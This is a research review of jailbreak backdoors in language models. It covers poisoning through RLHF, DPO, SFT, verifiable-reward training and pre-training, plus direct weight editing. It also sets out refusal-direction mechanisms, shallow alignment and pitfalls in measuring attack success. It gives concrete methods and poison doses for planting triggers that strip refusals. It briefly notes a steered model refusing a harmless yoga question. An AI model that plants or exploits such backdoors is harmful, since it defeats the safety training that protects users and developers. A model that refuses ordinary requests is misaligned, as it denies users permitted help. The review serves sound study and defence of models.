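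DPO can also teach a model to prefer a harmful answer without reliably teaching it to write one. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the training pairs favoured an attacker's response. After DPO, a 7B model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family preferred that response on 99.6% of the poisoned pairs, up from 1.3%. On new prompts, this preference carried over only partly to what the model wrote, probably because DPO rewards making the preferred response more likely than the rejected one, and a response can become the more likely of the two while still being too improbable for the model to produce.

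### Supervised fine-tuning, where the attacker writes the answers

In SFT the attacker supplies the answer as well as the prompt, so the model doesn't have to discover the harmful behaviour. In Qi and colleagues' attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, the data pairs harmful requests that contain the trigger with answers, and those that don't with refusals. Training makes both replies more likely, and because only the trigger reliably distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, the model comes to depend on it.

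The refusals in the training data are meant to keep the backdoor hidden. Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025) observed in *Wolf Hidden in Sheep's Conversations* that fine-tuning on openly harmful answers can undo a model's safety training even at very low poisoning rates, so that it answers harmful requests with or without the trigger. Researchers disagree about how far a trigger learned through SFT generalises, but it is very effective on requests like those in the poisoned data.

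Until recently, studies mostly reported the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the training data. This makes larger models seem safer, because they train on more data and an attacker would need more poisoned examples to reach the same percentage. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether the attacker instead needs a roughly fixed number of examples, regardless of the amount of clean data.

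For the jailbreak target they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta chat model with 8 billion parameters. They started from StrongReject, a public set of harmful questions, and had another model write about 2,000 more. They discarded questions that Llama did not refuse in the first place, and removed training questions that resembled the test questions. Each fine-tuning set then mixed three kinds of example:

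- ordinary harmless instructions with answers,
- harmful questions with refusals,
- harmful questions with the trigger and a harmful answer.

GPT-4o judged whether each reply to a test question complied.

The number of poisoned examples largely determined the triggered ASR, and raising the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. A hundred poisoned examples are 10% of the smaller set and about 0.1% of the larger one, so assuming that the attack needs a fixed percentage would overestimate the number required for the larger set by a factor of a hundred. Souly and colleagues also fitted a formula in which the required number grows roughly as $\log\log n$ for a dataset of size $n$, which barely rises over any realistic range. They warn that small changes to the data can produce a different formula, so the finding of slow growth is more reliable than the exact formula.

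One model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that carried the trigger and refused all of those without it. It refused 93% of the time when a similar-looking string replaced the trigger, so it had learned the trigger fairly precisely. Its refusals also rose from 6% to 39% on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Most of that increase came from the fine-tuning rather than the poison, since a copy trained on clean data refused 29%.

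Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, although it took more poisoned examples than Llama did. They could not explain the difference because OpenAI does not publish how the service trains models. The same work reports a figure of 50 to 90 examples for a different backdoor, which makes GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to German, but that figure does not indicate how many examples it takes to remove refusals.

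The finding has two limits that matter for jailbreaking. First, the number of refusals in each dataset always equalled the number of poisoned examples, so the extra clean data was all harmless instructions. A developer with a larger safety dataset would also have more refusals, and the experiment did not test whether those increase the number of poisoned examples needed. Second, the fine-tuning runs varied the amount of data but not the size of the model. The evidence that model size makes little difference comes from pre-training runs with a different target.

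The number of poisoned examples needed stayed nearly constant when they were scattered through the training data. When all of them came at the start and 100,000 clean examples followed, the triggered ASR fell almost to zero. Later clean data can evidently weaken a backdoor, even though clean data mixed in with the poison has little effect. The number needed also changed with the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights, so it is nearly constant only within a given training setup.

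Whether RLHF follows the same rule is an open question. Rando and Tramèr's attack poisoned 2,100 conversations, or 5% of the preference data. Against a developer with ten times as much data, an attacker would need 21,000 poisoned conversations if the percentage matters, but still only 2,100 if the number does. Rando and Tramèr lean towards the percentage. Two passes with 3% of the data poisoned showed the chat model a triggered prompt about 2,550 times, more than the roughly 2,100 in one pass at 5%, yet gave a weaker backdoor. But the two runs used different reward models. The trigger had lowered the reward model's accuracy only to 38.2% at 3%, against 28.2% at 5%, so the chat model in the 3% run was learning from a less corrupted reward model. Rando and Tramèr did not test adding clean data while keeping the number of poisoned conversations fixed, which would separate the two explanations.

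### Poisoning the text a model first learns from

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents in the pre-training data were enough to plant a backdoor that made the model produce random text after the trigger. A hundred documents were too few.

Souly and colleagues had a practical reason to avoid jailbreaking in these runs. A model fresh from pre-training has not learned to refuse and will continue a harmful text as readily as any other, so a trigger that makes it comply has no measurable effect. The backdoor can be detected only after the developer has trained the model to refuse, so testers would have to complete all of alignment training before knowing whether the attack worked.

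Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, had paid that cost, and theirs appears to be the study behind Reese and colleagues' summary. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, using the design of OLMo, an open model whose training data is public. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the tokens. Zhang and colleagues then aligned the models with SFT and DPO and tested four targets:

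- gibberish after a trigger,
- repeating the user's private prompt after a trigger,
- answering harmful requests after a trigger,
- a standing preference for one product or false fact, with no trigger at all.

Jailbreaking was the only attack that did not survive alignment. Its poisoned documents looked like chats in which a user makes a harmful request with the trigger and an assistant complies. On JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests, Llama Guard 2's ratings showed no consistent difference in safety between poisoned and clean models, even with the trigger in the prompt. The backdoor that made models output gibberish survived alignment at a poisoning rate as low as 0.001%.

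Jailbreaking failed with 100 million poisoned tokens (0.1% of 100 billion), more than two hundred times the roughly 420,000 tokens in the later study's 250 gibberish documents, although the models and training runs differed. A plausible reason is that the jailbreak documents teach the model to answer harmful requests, which it would do before alignment anyway. Alignment then trains the model to refuse harmful requests in general, and the trigger has to keep one exception alive throughout. Ordinary alignment does not act as directly on a habit of writing gibberish after a rare string.

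This failure does not prove that the attack cannot work. The trigger did change the models' behaviour, often making them produce incoherent text after a harmful request. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn something as complicated as a coherent answer to a dangerous question, since each was trained on only about 5% of the data in a full OLMo run. The same poison might create a working backdoor in a more capable model. An attacker could also realistically supply enough of it. Zhang and colleagues estimate that someone who edited Wikipedia at the right moments could control up to 0.27% of OLMo's pre-training data, nearly three times the dose they used.

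### Rewards that a program can check

Developers now train reasoning models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model answers a mathematics or programming problem, and a program checks whether the answer is right. RLVR uses no annotators to rank answers and no reward model, so an attacker has no labels to flip and can only add problems.

*Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) showed that this is enough. The poisoned prompts combine a checkable problem with a harmful request, and their instructions tie the two together so that a model that refuses the request stops before it reaches the solution. The checking program works as the developer intended, giving no credit to a refusal, because it contains no solution, and full credit to any reply that solves the problem, whatever else it contains.

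The training algorithm turns this into pressure against refusing. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and gives answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, an advantage of

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(\mathbf{r})}{\text{std}(\mathbf{r})}.$$

Suppose the model writes four answers to a poisoned prompt. Three refuse and get a reward of 0, and one complies, solves the problem and gets a reward of 1. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the compliant answer an advantage of about 1.7 and each refusal an advantage of about −0.6. Training then makes the compliant answer more likely and the refusals less likely. If all four answers had been refusals, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the prompt.

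As in Rando and Tramèr's attack, the model has to produce some harmful answers on its own before a reward can reinforce them. Guo and colleagues elicit these answers by using a long set of instructions as the trigger, where Rando and Tramèr used a single word. The instructions already work as a mild prompt jailbreak. By one of the study's measures, they raised the share of JailbreakBench requests that an untampered 7B Qwen2.5 model answered from 2% to 18%. After poisoned training, the share rose to 59%. Roughly a quarter of the total rise therefore came from the wording of the trigger, and the rest from the backdoor. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a trigger this long is easier to detect than a short string.

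Guo and colleagues added 200 poisoned prompts to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems, or around 2% of the data. They tried this on five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, in mathematics, science and programming. With the trigger, the poisoned models gave harmful answers to between 60.5% and 76.3% of requests, compared with 9% to 24.6% for the original models. As in the fine-tuning experiments, the quantity of clean data made little difference. In the mathematics setting, a 3B model trained only on the 200 poisoned prompts gave harmful answers to 73.5% of requests, and one also trained on 8,000 clean problems did so for 74.4%. Guo and colleagues had selected the 200 prompts from a larger pool, and backdoors planted without that selection were weaker.

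They also planted backdoors through SFT and RLHF, using 50, 100 and 200 poisoned examples each. SFT was the most efficient. On a 3B Qwen2.5 model, 50 examples gave a triggered attack success rate of 67.4%, close to the 68.9% that RLVR reached with 200. But with 200 examples, SFT lowered the model's average score on four general benchmarks from 45.6 to 42.7, while RLVR left it at 45.5. RLHF was the hardest route and gave the lowest triggered success rate. That agrees with Rando and Tramèr, although 200 examples would be very few by their measure.

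### Editing the weights directly

Chen, Zhang and Pei (2025), in *Injecting Universal Jailbreak Backdoors into LLMs in Minutes*, planted a backdoor without any poisoned data. Their method, JailbreakEdit, adapts a technique for correcting outdated facts in a trained model without retraining it.

The technique relies on a hypothesis about where a language model keeps what it knows. Each layer contains a small network that turns its input into a list of numbers, the key $k$, and multiplies this by a matrix $W$ to get another list, the value $v = Wk$, which influences the next word. On this view a fact is a link between a key and a value. To change one link and leave the rest alone, the editor looks for a new matrix $\hat{W}$ that solves

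$$\min_{\hat{W}} \lVert \hat{W}K - V \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{W}\tilde{k} = \tilde{v},$$

where $K$ and $V$ hold the model's existing keys and values. Someone correcting a fact would let $\tilde{k}$ stand for, say, the name of a country and $\tilde{v}$ for its new capital. In JailbreakEdit, $\tilde{k}$ represents the trigger, and $\tilde{v}$ is a value that makes the model begin its reply by agreeing.

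When Chen and colleagues used earlier editing methods to link a trigger to the single word "Sure", the model began its reply with "Sure", but its safety training still prevented a harmful answer. Targeting a range of agreeable openings at once worked better.

Chen and colleagues tested four chat models of 6 to 13 billion parameters, including Llama-2-7b-chat. With the trigger, each edited model followed more than 61% of the harmful requests, and the highest rate was 90.38%. Without the trigger, most of the models stayed within five percentage points of their original rates. The edit took minutes and changed one matrix, which puts it within reach of people who couldn't afford a training run. Chen and colleagues also argue that poisoning SFT and RLHF datasets is less practical than the literature assumes, because these datasets tend to be small and carefully curated. Their own attack requires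 greater access, because the attacker must have full control of the weights.

### The doses side by side

A developer who inspects training data will find no trace of a weight edit. Inspection can also miss backdoors planted through data. Kong and colleagues planted jailbreak backdoors with fine-tuning examples that contained no harmful text, so filtering for harmful content alone is not enough.

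The table lists what each route required. The last column is a poor basis for ranking the attacks, because the results come from different models, test prompts and judges, and because Rando and Tramèr measured a fall in reward while the others counted harmful answers. The amounts of poisoned data are easier to compare, at least by order of magnitude.

| Study | Route | Access the attacker needs | Poisoned data | Models | Result |
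|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | RLHF, reward model only | Writing prompts and ranking answers | 0.5%, or 212 conversations | LLaMA-2 7B and 13B | Accuracy with trigger fell from 73.3% to 42.5% (7B) |
| Rando and Tramèr | RLHF, through to the chat model | The same, and the developer must reuse the prompts | About 5%, or 2,100 conversations; 3% with two passes (7B) | LLaMA-2 7B and 13B | Trigger worked on unseen prompts |
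| Souly and colleagues | SFT | Adding fine-tuning examples | 100 in 1,000; the count mattered more than the share | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 96% compliance with trigger |
| Guo and colleagues | SFT | Adding fine-tuning examples | 50 examples | Qwen2.5-3B | 67.4% triggered ASR |
| Guo and colleagues | RLVR | Adding problems with checkable answers | 200 selected prompts, about 2% | Five models, 3B to 14B | 60.5% to 76.3% triggered ASR |
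| Zhang and colleagues | Pre-training | Editing web text that developers collect | 0.1%, or 100 million tokens | Five OLMo-style models, 604M to 7B | Backdoor did not survive alignment |
| Chen and colleagues | Weight editing | Full control of the weights | None | Four chat models, 6B to 13B | 61% to 90.4% triggered ASR |

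## Why does one trigger unlock requests that were never in the poisoned data?

An attacker who poisons a fine-tuning set with a hundred harmful requests may get a model that answers hundreds of others when the trigger is present. Published results differ on when this happens. Rando and Tramèr got no universal backdoor from poisoning supervised fine-tuning alone, but later teams got apparently universal ones this way with far less poisoned data.

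### Two tests in which the trigger did not generalise

Rando and Tramèr suspected that RLHF made their backdoor universal. To check, they trained 7B LLaMA-2 models with SFT only, using the data that had worked in the full attack, with 5% or 10% of it poisoned. The trigger did not unlock unseen prompts and topics in these models, so they concluded that RLHF caused the generalisation.

Their murder-only test complicates that conclusion. Even after the full RLHF process, the chat model's trigger did little outside the poisoned topic. The reward model had generalised much further. With 3% of the data poisoned, the trigger cut the reward model's accuracy on the ordinary test set, which covers many topics, from 73.7% to 30.2%, compared with 38.2% for random poisoning at the same rate. The reward model had therefore learned to favour harmful answers on many subjects, but the chat model trained on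 its scores had not learned to write them.

A likely reason is that policy optimisation reuses the annotators' prompts, so every triggered prompt the chat model was trained on during this stage was about murder. It could not earn a reward for a harmful answer on another subject. Rando and Tramèr did not test this explanation, but their result shows that RLHF alone is not enough and that the range of triggered prompts also matters.

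### Why later fine-tuning attacks fared better

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with refusals and 100 with a trigger paired with answers. On HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, the model gave harmful answers to 90.9% of requests with the trigger and 7.6% without it. For a Gemma chat model from Google, the rates were 82.3% and 2.0%.

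The table sets these results beside three others. In the last row, Kong and colleagues reproduced an existing attack.

| Study | Starting model | Poisoned examples | Test requests | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr, SFT only | LLaMA-2 7B, pre-trained only | 5% or 10% of the harmlessness data | Unseen prompts from the same dataset | Clean reward model | No universal backdoor |
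| Qi, Panda and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100 | 330 from HEx-PHI | GPT-4 | 90.9% with trigger, 7.6% without |
| Souly and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 | StrongReject | GPT-4o | 96% with trigger, 0% without |
| Kong and colleagues, with refusals added to the data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | About 50 | 120 from AdvBench | GPT-4o | 63.3% with trigger, 0% without |

Too little poisoned data cannot explain the first row. Five per cent of Rando and Tramèr's data was about 2,100 conversations, roughly twenty times what the other teams used.

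The starting model is probably the main explanation. Rando and Tramèr began with a model that had no safety training, so SFT had to teach it to hold a conversation, to refuse, and to make an exception for the trigger, all at once. In their clean baselines, models with SFT alone gave markedly more harmful answers than models that had also been through RLHF, so a trigger had fewer refusals to remove after SFT alone. The other teams began with chat models that already refused almost every harmful request. None of these teams ran the same poisoned SFT on a pre-trained model and on its chat version, which would test this explanation directly.

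Rando and Tramèr's poisoned examples were also individually weaker than those of Qi, Panda and colleagues, who paired triggered requests with answers that complied. Rando and Tramèr only swapped the labels on existing pairs of model-written answers, so the answer marked as better was the worse of the two. Annotators often disagree, so it was probably only slightly worse in many cases.

Similar test prompts could also make a backdoor look more universal than it is. Kong and colleagues used AdvBench both as the source of poisoned examples for the five older attacks in their comparison and as the test set for every attack. Keeping the two groups of requests separate rules out exact copies but not rewordings. If the poisoned data includes a request for a fake bank website and the test set includes one for a fraudulent banking page, answering the second shows very little generalisation. AdvBench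 results therefore need a check for near-duplicates before they can support a claim of universality. Near-duplicates cannot explain the whole disagreement, though. Souly and colleagues removed training questions that resembled their test questions and still got 96%, and the 90.9% comes from a different benchmark with 11 categories of harm.

The studies also scored answers differently. Rando and Tramèr measured a drop in reward instead of counting harmful answers, so a trigger that unlocked one request in five might have changed the scores too little to look like a backdoor. Other judges can overestimate success. For one of Kong and colleagues' backdoored models, a judge that looked for refusal phrases reported 80.8% success where GPT-4o found 12.5%. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were the judges for the two highest rates in the table, so lenient phrase-matching did not produce those rates.

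A comparison by Kong and colleagues suggests that the trigger contributes little to the generalisation. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 500 examples, 50 of which were harmful requests that contained the trigger and were paired with answers. The model then complied with 72.5% of harmful test requests with the trigger and 73.3% without it. When they added harmful requests paired with refusals to the training data, compliance fell to 63.3% with the trigger and 0% without it.

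Fine-tuning a model to answer harmful requests on one topic also makes it answer them on others, even without a trigger, as the ten-example experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo showed. Training it to refuse generalizes too. A dataset that contains both kinds of example teaches the model two general behaviors, and the trigger determines which one it uses.

### Refusal as a single direction

Work on the internals of chat models offers a reason why these habits are so broad. As a model reads a prompt, each layer represents each token as a list of numbers, often thousands long, called an activation. The list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction in that space is a particular combination of the numbers, and a model may use one direction for one concept.

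Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a chat model, averaged the activations $h$ for each group just after the instruction, and subtracted:

$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

This gives one candidate for each layer and position, and they kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on separate validation prompts.

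Arditi and colleagues then tested $r$ in 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. When they removed the component along $r$ from every activation, the models stopped refusing most of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. When they added $r$, the models refused harmless requests. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Because both interventions changed the models' behaviour, they are causal evidence that $r$ affects refusal.

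The system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) also affected refusal. On another benchmark, Llama-2-7B-Chat with the direction removed gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests when it had no system prompt and 22.6% when it had Meta's default one, which contains safety guidelines. Arditi and colleagues also caution that they do not know what the direction represents, and that it could be "harm" or "danger" as easily as refusal.

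If refusal works roughly like this, it is easy to see how a trigger could generalise. Let $s(x)$ be how far the activation for prompt $x$ extends along $r$, and suppose the model refuses when $s(x)$ is above some threshold $c$. Suppose also that poisoned training teaches the model one thing, to lower this score by $\delta$ whenever the trigger $\tau$ is present:

$$s(x+\tau) = s(x) - \delta.$$

Suppose the refusal threshold is 5 and the trigger lowers every request's score by $\delta = 4$. A request about burglary that scores 7 falls to 3, and the model answers it. A request about forged prescriptions that scores 8 falls to 4, and the model answers it too, even if every poisoned example was about burglary, because a request's subject affects the outcome only through its score. A request that scores 10 falls only to 6, so the model still refuses it.

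The murder-only result shows that real models don't always behave like a pure switch, which would have removed refusals on every topic. That chat model was learning to refuse and learning the exception in the same training run, and it may have learned "trigger and murder" as one condition. Arditi and colleagues studied only chat models that had finished training.

### More than one direction

Later work has found more than one refusal direction, which matters for backdoors. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computes a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and finds that they differ. Safety refusals resemble one another more than they resemble refusals made because the model lacks an ability or the question is too vague. Yet steering along any of these directions produces much the same trade-off, in which refusing fewer harmless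 requests also means refusing fewer harmful ones. The paper attributes this to a core of internal features that all kinds of refusal share, with other features shaping the style of each kind. Removing one direction also leaves other components of refusal in place.

A trigger that suppresses the shared core of refusal would affect many kinds of request at once. The leftover components could explain why triggered success rates are usually below 100%.

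*Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, summarises two further challenges. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions, which they call concept cones, that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and showed that some prompt jailbreaks suppress the refusal direction while the harmfulness direction still marks the request as harmful. A backdoor could work the same way, by stopping the model from refusing a bomb-making request that it still classifies as harmful.

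### What a trigger does to the refusal direction

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, estimated the refusal direction in LLaMA-2-7B with the same subtraction of averages. They then compared 100 pairs of conversations in a backdoored setting. The two conversations in each pair ended in the same harmful request and differed earlier by one word, which was either the trigger or a neutral word. The trigger lowered the activation's score along the refusal direction in 95 pairs, and the average score fell from 71.04 to 67.89.

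Chance would almost never produce 95 out of 100, so the shift is real. Its size is harder to interpret because the comparison covers only harmful requests. A fall of about 3 points out of 71 could be most of the distance to the score of a harmless request or a small part of it. Zhang, Guan and colleagues measured the score at the last layer, where the next word is nearly determined, so the lower score could be either a cause or a result of the decision to comply. They did not intervene on the score, so their result is a correlation, although a very consistent one.

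Mahmoud and colleagues took the average activation for triggered prompts in backdoored models, subtracted the average for prompts without the trigger, and steered the models with the resulting direction. Steering against it cut the success of their jailbreak backdoor by 79.8%. Adding it when the prompt had no trigger produced the jailbreak behaviour 89.9% of the time. One direction can therefore account for most of the trigger's effect, as the switch account predicts.

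This direction differs from Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction. Steering against it also reduced the success of a refusal-causing backdoor by 77.0%. If the direction only made the model refuse less, steering against it should have strengthened that backdoor. Mahmoud and colleagues think the features they found switch the model between modes of behaviour, but say the features' exact role is unclear. Their steering worked poorly on a sentiment backdoor planted by editing weights, so some backdoors may work through a different mechanism.

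Restoring the refusal direction in a backdoored model while the trigger is present would test whether these results are connected. If the model went back to refusing, the trigger would have been working through that direction. Neither team reports running this experiment.

### Why the first few words matter so much

Refusals have a second weakness, which is that safety training mostly affects how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues call this *shallow* safety alignment. Let $h$ be a harmful answer to request $x$, $h_1$ its first token and $h_{>1}$ the rest. The probability that the model writes the whole answer is

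$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x) \times p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

Training can bring the probability of a complete harmful answer close to zero by lowering only the probability that the model starts one. The model then learns little about stopping a harmful answer it has already started.

The safety of chat models seems to depend heavily on the first words of their replies. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of HEx-PHI requests. Qi, Panda and colleagues also tested the version of Llama-2-7B without safety training, which answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully. When they made each of its replies start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate dropped to 2.1%, which made the unaligned model look almost as safe as an aligned one.

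They also tested how much a backdoor depends on the first few words of the answer. They repeated the poisoned fine-tuning with a strong limit on how far training could shift the model's probabilities for the first five tokens of its answer, and a much weaker limit after that. With the trigger present, the attack's success rate fell from 90.9% to 10.9% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 82.3% to 1.9% on the Gemma model. The models still gained nearly as much from ordinary fine-tuning tasks as they did without the limits, so the drop was not simply a failure to learn. This is causal evidence that the attack works largely by changing the first few words.

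But changing only the opening words is usually not enough. Kong and colleagues trained eight models to respond to a trigger with only a short agreeable opening. As judged by GPT-4o, seven of them answered between 5.8% and 16.7% of triggered harmful requests, and they often agreed and then refused. The eighth, an open Chinese model called GLM-4-9B, answered 58.3% when the opening was a full sentence. Chen and colleagues had run into the same problem when they edited a model to begin with "Sure".

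Qi, Panda and colleagues also started Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies with the opening tokens of an actual harmful answer. The model went on to give harmful content 42.1% of the time after 5 tokens and 57.0% after 40. Those openings already contained part of an answer, whereas "Sure" commits the model to very little. Even after 40 tokens, the model often did not go on to give harmful content, so its safety training must have some effect beyond the opening.

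*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures that effect by comparing how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe answer. After standard DPO, the average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 was 3.3, which is weak but well above zero. Presenting the training examples in a different order raised it to 9.0. How soon a model returns to refusing therefore depends partly on how it was trained, and an attack that relies on the opening of the answer may work less well on models trained to suppress later tokens more strongly.

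The model also has the information it needs to stop partway through a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports an experiment that inserts the markers that normally open the assistant's turn into a partly written answer. At those markers, the activations for harmful and harmless content became easier to tell apart as the answer grew longer. The difference was much weaker at the answer's own tokens. The experiment shows that the model can register harm late in an answer, but not how often it acts on this in ordinary conversations, where nobody inserts such markers mid-answer.

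A successful trigger therefore has to change the opening of the answer and keep the model from refusing later. Poisoned data with complete answers trains both. The trigger also stays in the prompt while the model writes, so it can keep influencing each new token, much as Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction at every position. It is unknown whether a trigger suppresses the refusal signal throughout the answer. Zhang, Guan and colleagues took their measurement at the last token of the request, before the model began its answer.

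## What does the attack success rate measure when the target is refusal removal?

Suppose a paper reports that a chatbot answers 90% of harmful requests when they contain a trigger. The model may have a well-hidden backdoor, or it may answer just as many without the trigger. The testers may also have used a judge that counts nonsense as an answer. To tell these cases apart, a reader needs to know the rate without the trigger and how the testers defined success.

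### Two rates and the gap between them

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be harmful test requests, $f^*$ the suspect model and $\tau$ the trigger. Let $J(x, y)$ be a judge that returns 1 if the reply $y$ counts as a success on request $x$, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{triggered ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(x_i, f^*(x_i+\tau)\big), \qquad \text{untriggered ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(x_i, f^*(x_i)\big),$$

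and the trigger gain is the triggered rate minus the untriggered one. Both use the same model and the same requests.

The table shows five invented models, each tested on 100 harmful requests.

| Invented model | Answers with trigger | Answers without trigger | Trigger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working backdoor | 90 | 4 | 86 |
| Safety training lost, no backdoor | 91 | 90 | 1 |
| Weak backdoor | 44 | 4 | 40 |
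| Strong backdoor, damaged refusals | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| Never tampered with | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The second model ranks first by triggered ASR, although its trigger does nothing. Untriggered ASR doesn't distinguish the working backdoor from the weak one, and barely distinguishes either from the untouched model. Trigger gain avoids both problems but gives the third and fourth models the same score. The third would probably pass an audit but would not satisfy its owner. The fourth does what its owner wants, but any auditor who asked it a few harmful questions would notice the problem.

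The gain also depends on how often the model answered harmful requests before the attack. If it already answered 84% of them, a trigger can add at most 16 percentage points. The attacker can raise this limit by training the model to refuse more often when the trigger is absent, as happened with Mistral in Li and colleagues' experiments. The gain then rises even if the trigger works no better.

### What the untampered model adds

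None of these numbers shows whether the tampering was necessary. Some strings work as prompt jailbreaks on a model that nobody has touched, so a tester should also run the original model $f$ with and without the trigger string. Write $T$ and $U$ for the tampered model's triggered and untriggered rates, and $T_0$ and $U_0$ for the original's. The part of the gain that comes from the tampering is

$$(T - U) - (T_0 - U_0).$$

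Suppose the working backdoor from the table, with $T = 90$ and $U = 4$, was made from a model that scored $T_0 = 70$ and $U_0 = 3$. The string adds 86 points on the tampered model and 67 on the original, so the tampering contributed only 19 points of the gain. The tampering gave somebody who already had the string $T - T_0 = 20$ points, and it weakened refusals for everybody else by $U - U_0 = 1$ point.

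As a control, Rando and Tramèr tested the trigger "SUDO" on their clean model, where it had no effect. Guo and colleagues needed this control more, because their long trigger was a mild jailbreak even without a backdoor. Li and colleagues report the attack success rate of each untampered model with and without a trigger, which many papers leave out. But they give only one triggered rate per model, which can't be the right control for all five attacks they compare, because the attacks use different triggers.

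### Searching for refusals

Everything above takes the judge $J$ as given. The simplest judge checks each reply against a list of refusal phrases, like the one Wang and colleagues used, and counts any reply that contains none of them as a success.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much the choice matters. They ran eight prompt jailbreaks on three small open models with 50 AdvBench requests, and applied three judges: a phrase list, a classifier trained on human preferences, and the language model Qwen3-30B following written scoring instructions. Three of the attacks show the spread:

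| Prompt jailbreak | Phrase list | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating the request into a little-used language | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Wrapping it in nested fiction | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Rewording it persuasively | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranked best of the eight attacks when scored by the phrase list or the classifier, and worst when scored by Qwen3. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 replies to translated attacks that the classifier's scorer had selected from one model, Vicuna-7B. In 31 of them, the model had only translated the request back into English, which neither refuses the request nor helps with it.

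These percentages come from prompt jailbreaks on clean models, so they don't measure the effect of any backdoor. But the same kinds of reply also appear in backdoor experiments. Zhang and colleagues' pre-training trigger often produced incoherent text, which a phrase list would count as a success. Rando and Tramèr's most heavily poisoned models answered some untriggered requests with an ellipsis. A phrase list would count that as harmful compliance, which would inflate the untriggered ASR even though the reply contains no harmful content.

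A test that takes even less compute uses only the first token of the reply. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) uses it while editing a jailbroken model's activations until the model refuses again. A reply counts as a refusal if its first token matches the first token of the model's original refusal. Kumar and Ahuja also checked how often this could go wrong by comparing each refused request with a jailbroken version that the model had answered. The refusal and the answer began with the same word in 102 of 1,018 pairs (10.0%) for a Llama model and 82 of 1,504 (5.5%) for a Gemma model. In one example, the model opens with a refusal and then answers anyway in a fictional "Developer Mode". In another, the prompt tells the model to start with the Roman numeral "I", and many refusals also start with "I".

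The errors cluster in a few kinds of jailbreak, where they are very common, so an average error rate of 5% or 10% understates the rate for those kinds. Backdoors can also cause the opposite error, because Kong and colleagues' models often agreed to a triggered request and then refused it, which a first-token test would score as a success.

### Judging whether the reply helps

A model that doesn't refuse may still not give the attacker the information they want. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a published claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded 43% of the time against GPT-4. The published example stopped partway through what looked like a real answer. The full replies they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

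Their own scoring method has a language model decide whether the reply refuses ($r = 1$) or not ($r = 0$), and then rate how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) it is, each from 1 to 5. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$z = (1 - r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}.$$

A compliant reply with $s = 4$ and $c = 3$ scores $5/8$, or about 0.63. A vague one with $s = c = 2$ scores 0.25, and a refusal scores 0 however well written it is. Nguyen and colleagues gave Qwen3 these instructions and counted any score above 0.5 as a success.

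To find out which judges agree with people, Souly, Lu and colleagues collected replies to 17 kinds of jailbreak from four models. One of the four had been stripped of its safety training so that the set would include some properly harmful answers. Five people rated the replies, and the median rating served as the truth for 1,361 of them. On a scale from 0 to 1:

| Judge | Average overestimate | Average error | Average error where people saw some harm | Agreement on the ranking of jailbreaks |
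|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | 0.484 | 0.580 | 0.372 | −0.394 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | −0.161 | 0.197 | 0.761 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.239 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT instructions | 0.012 | 0.077 | 0.196 | 0.846 |

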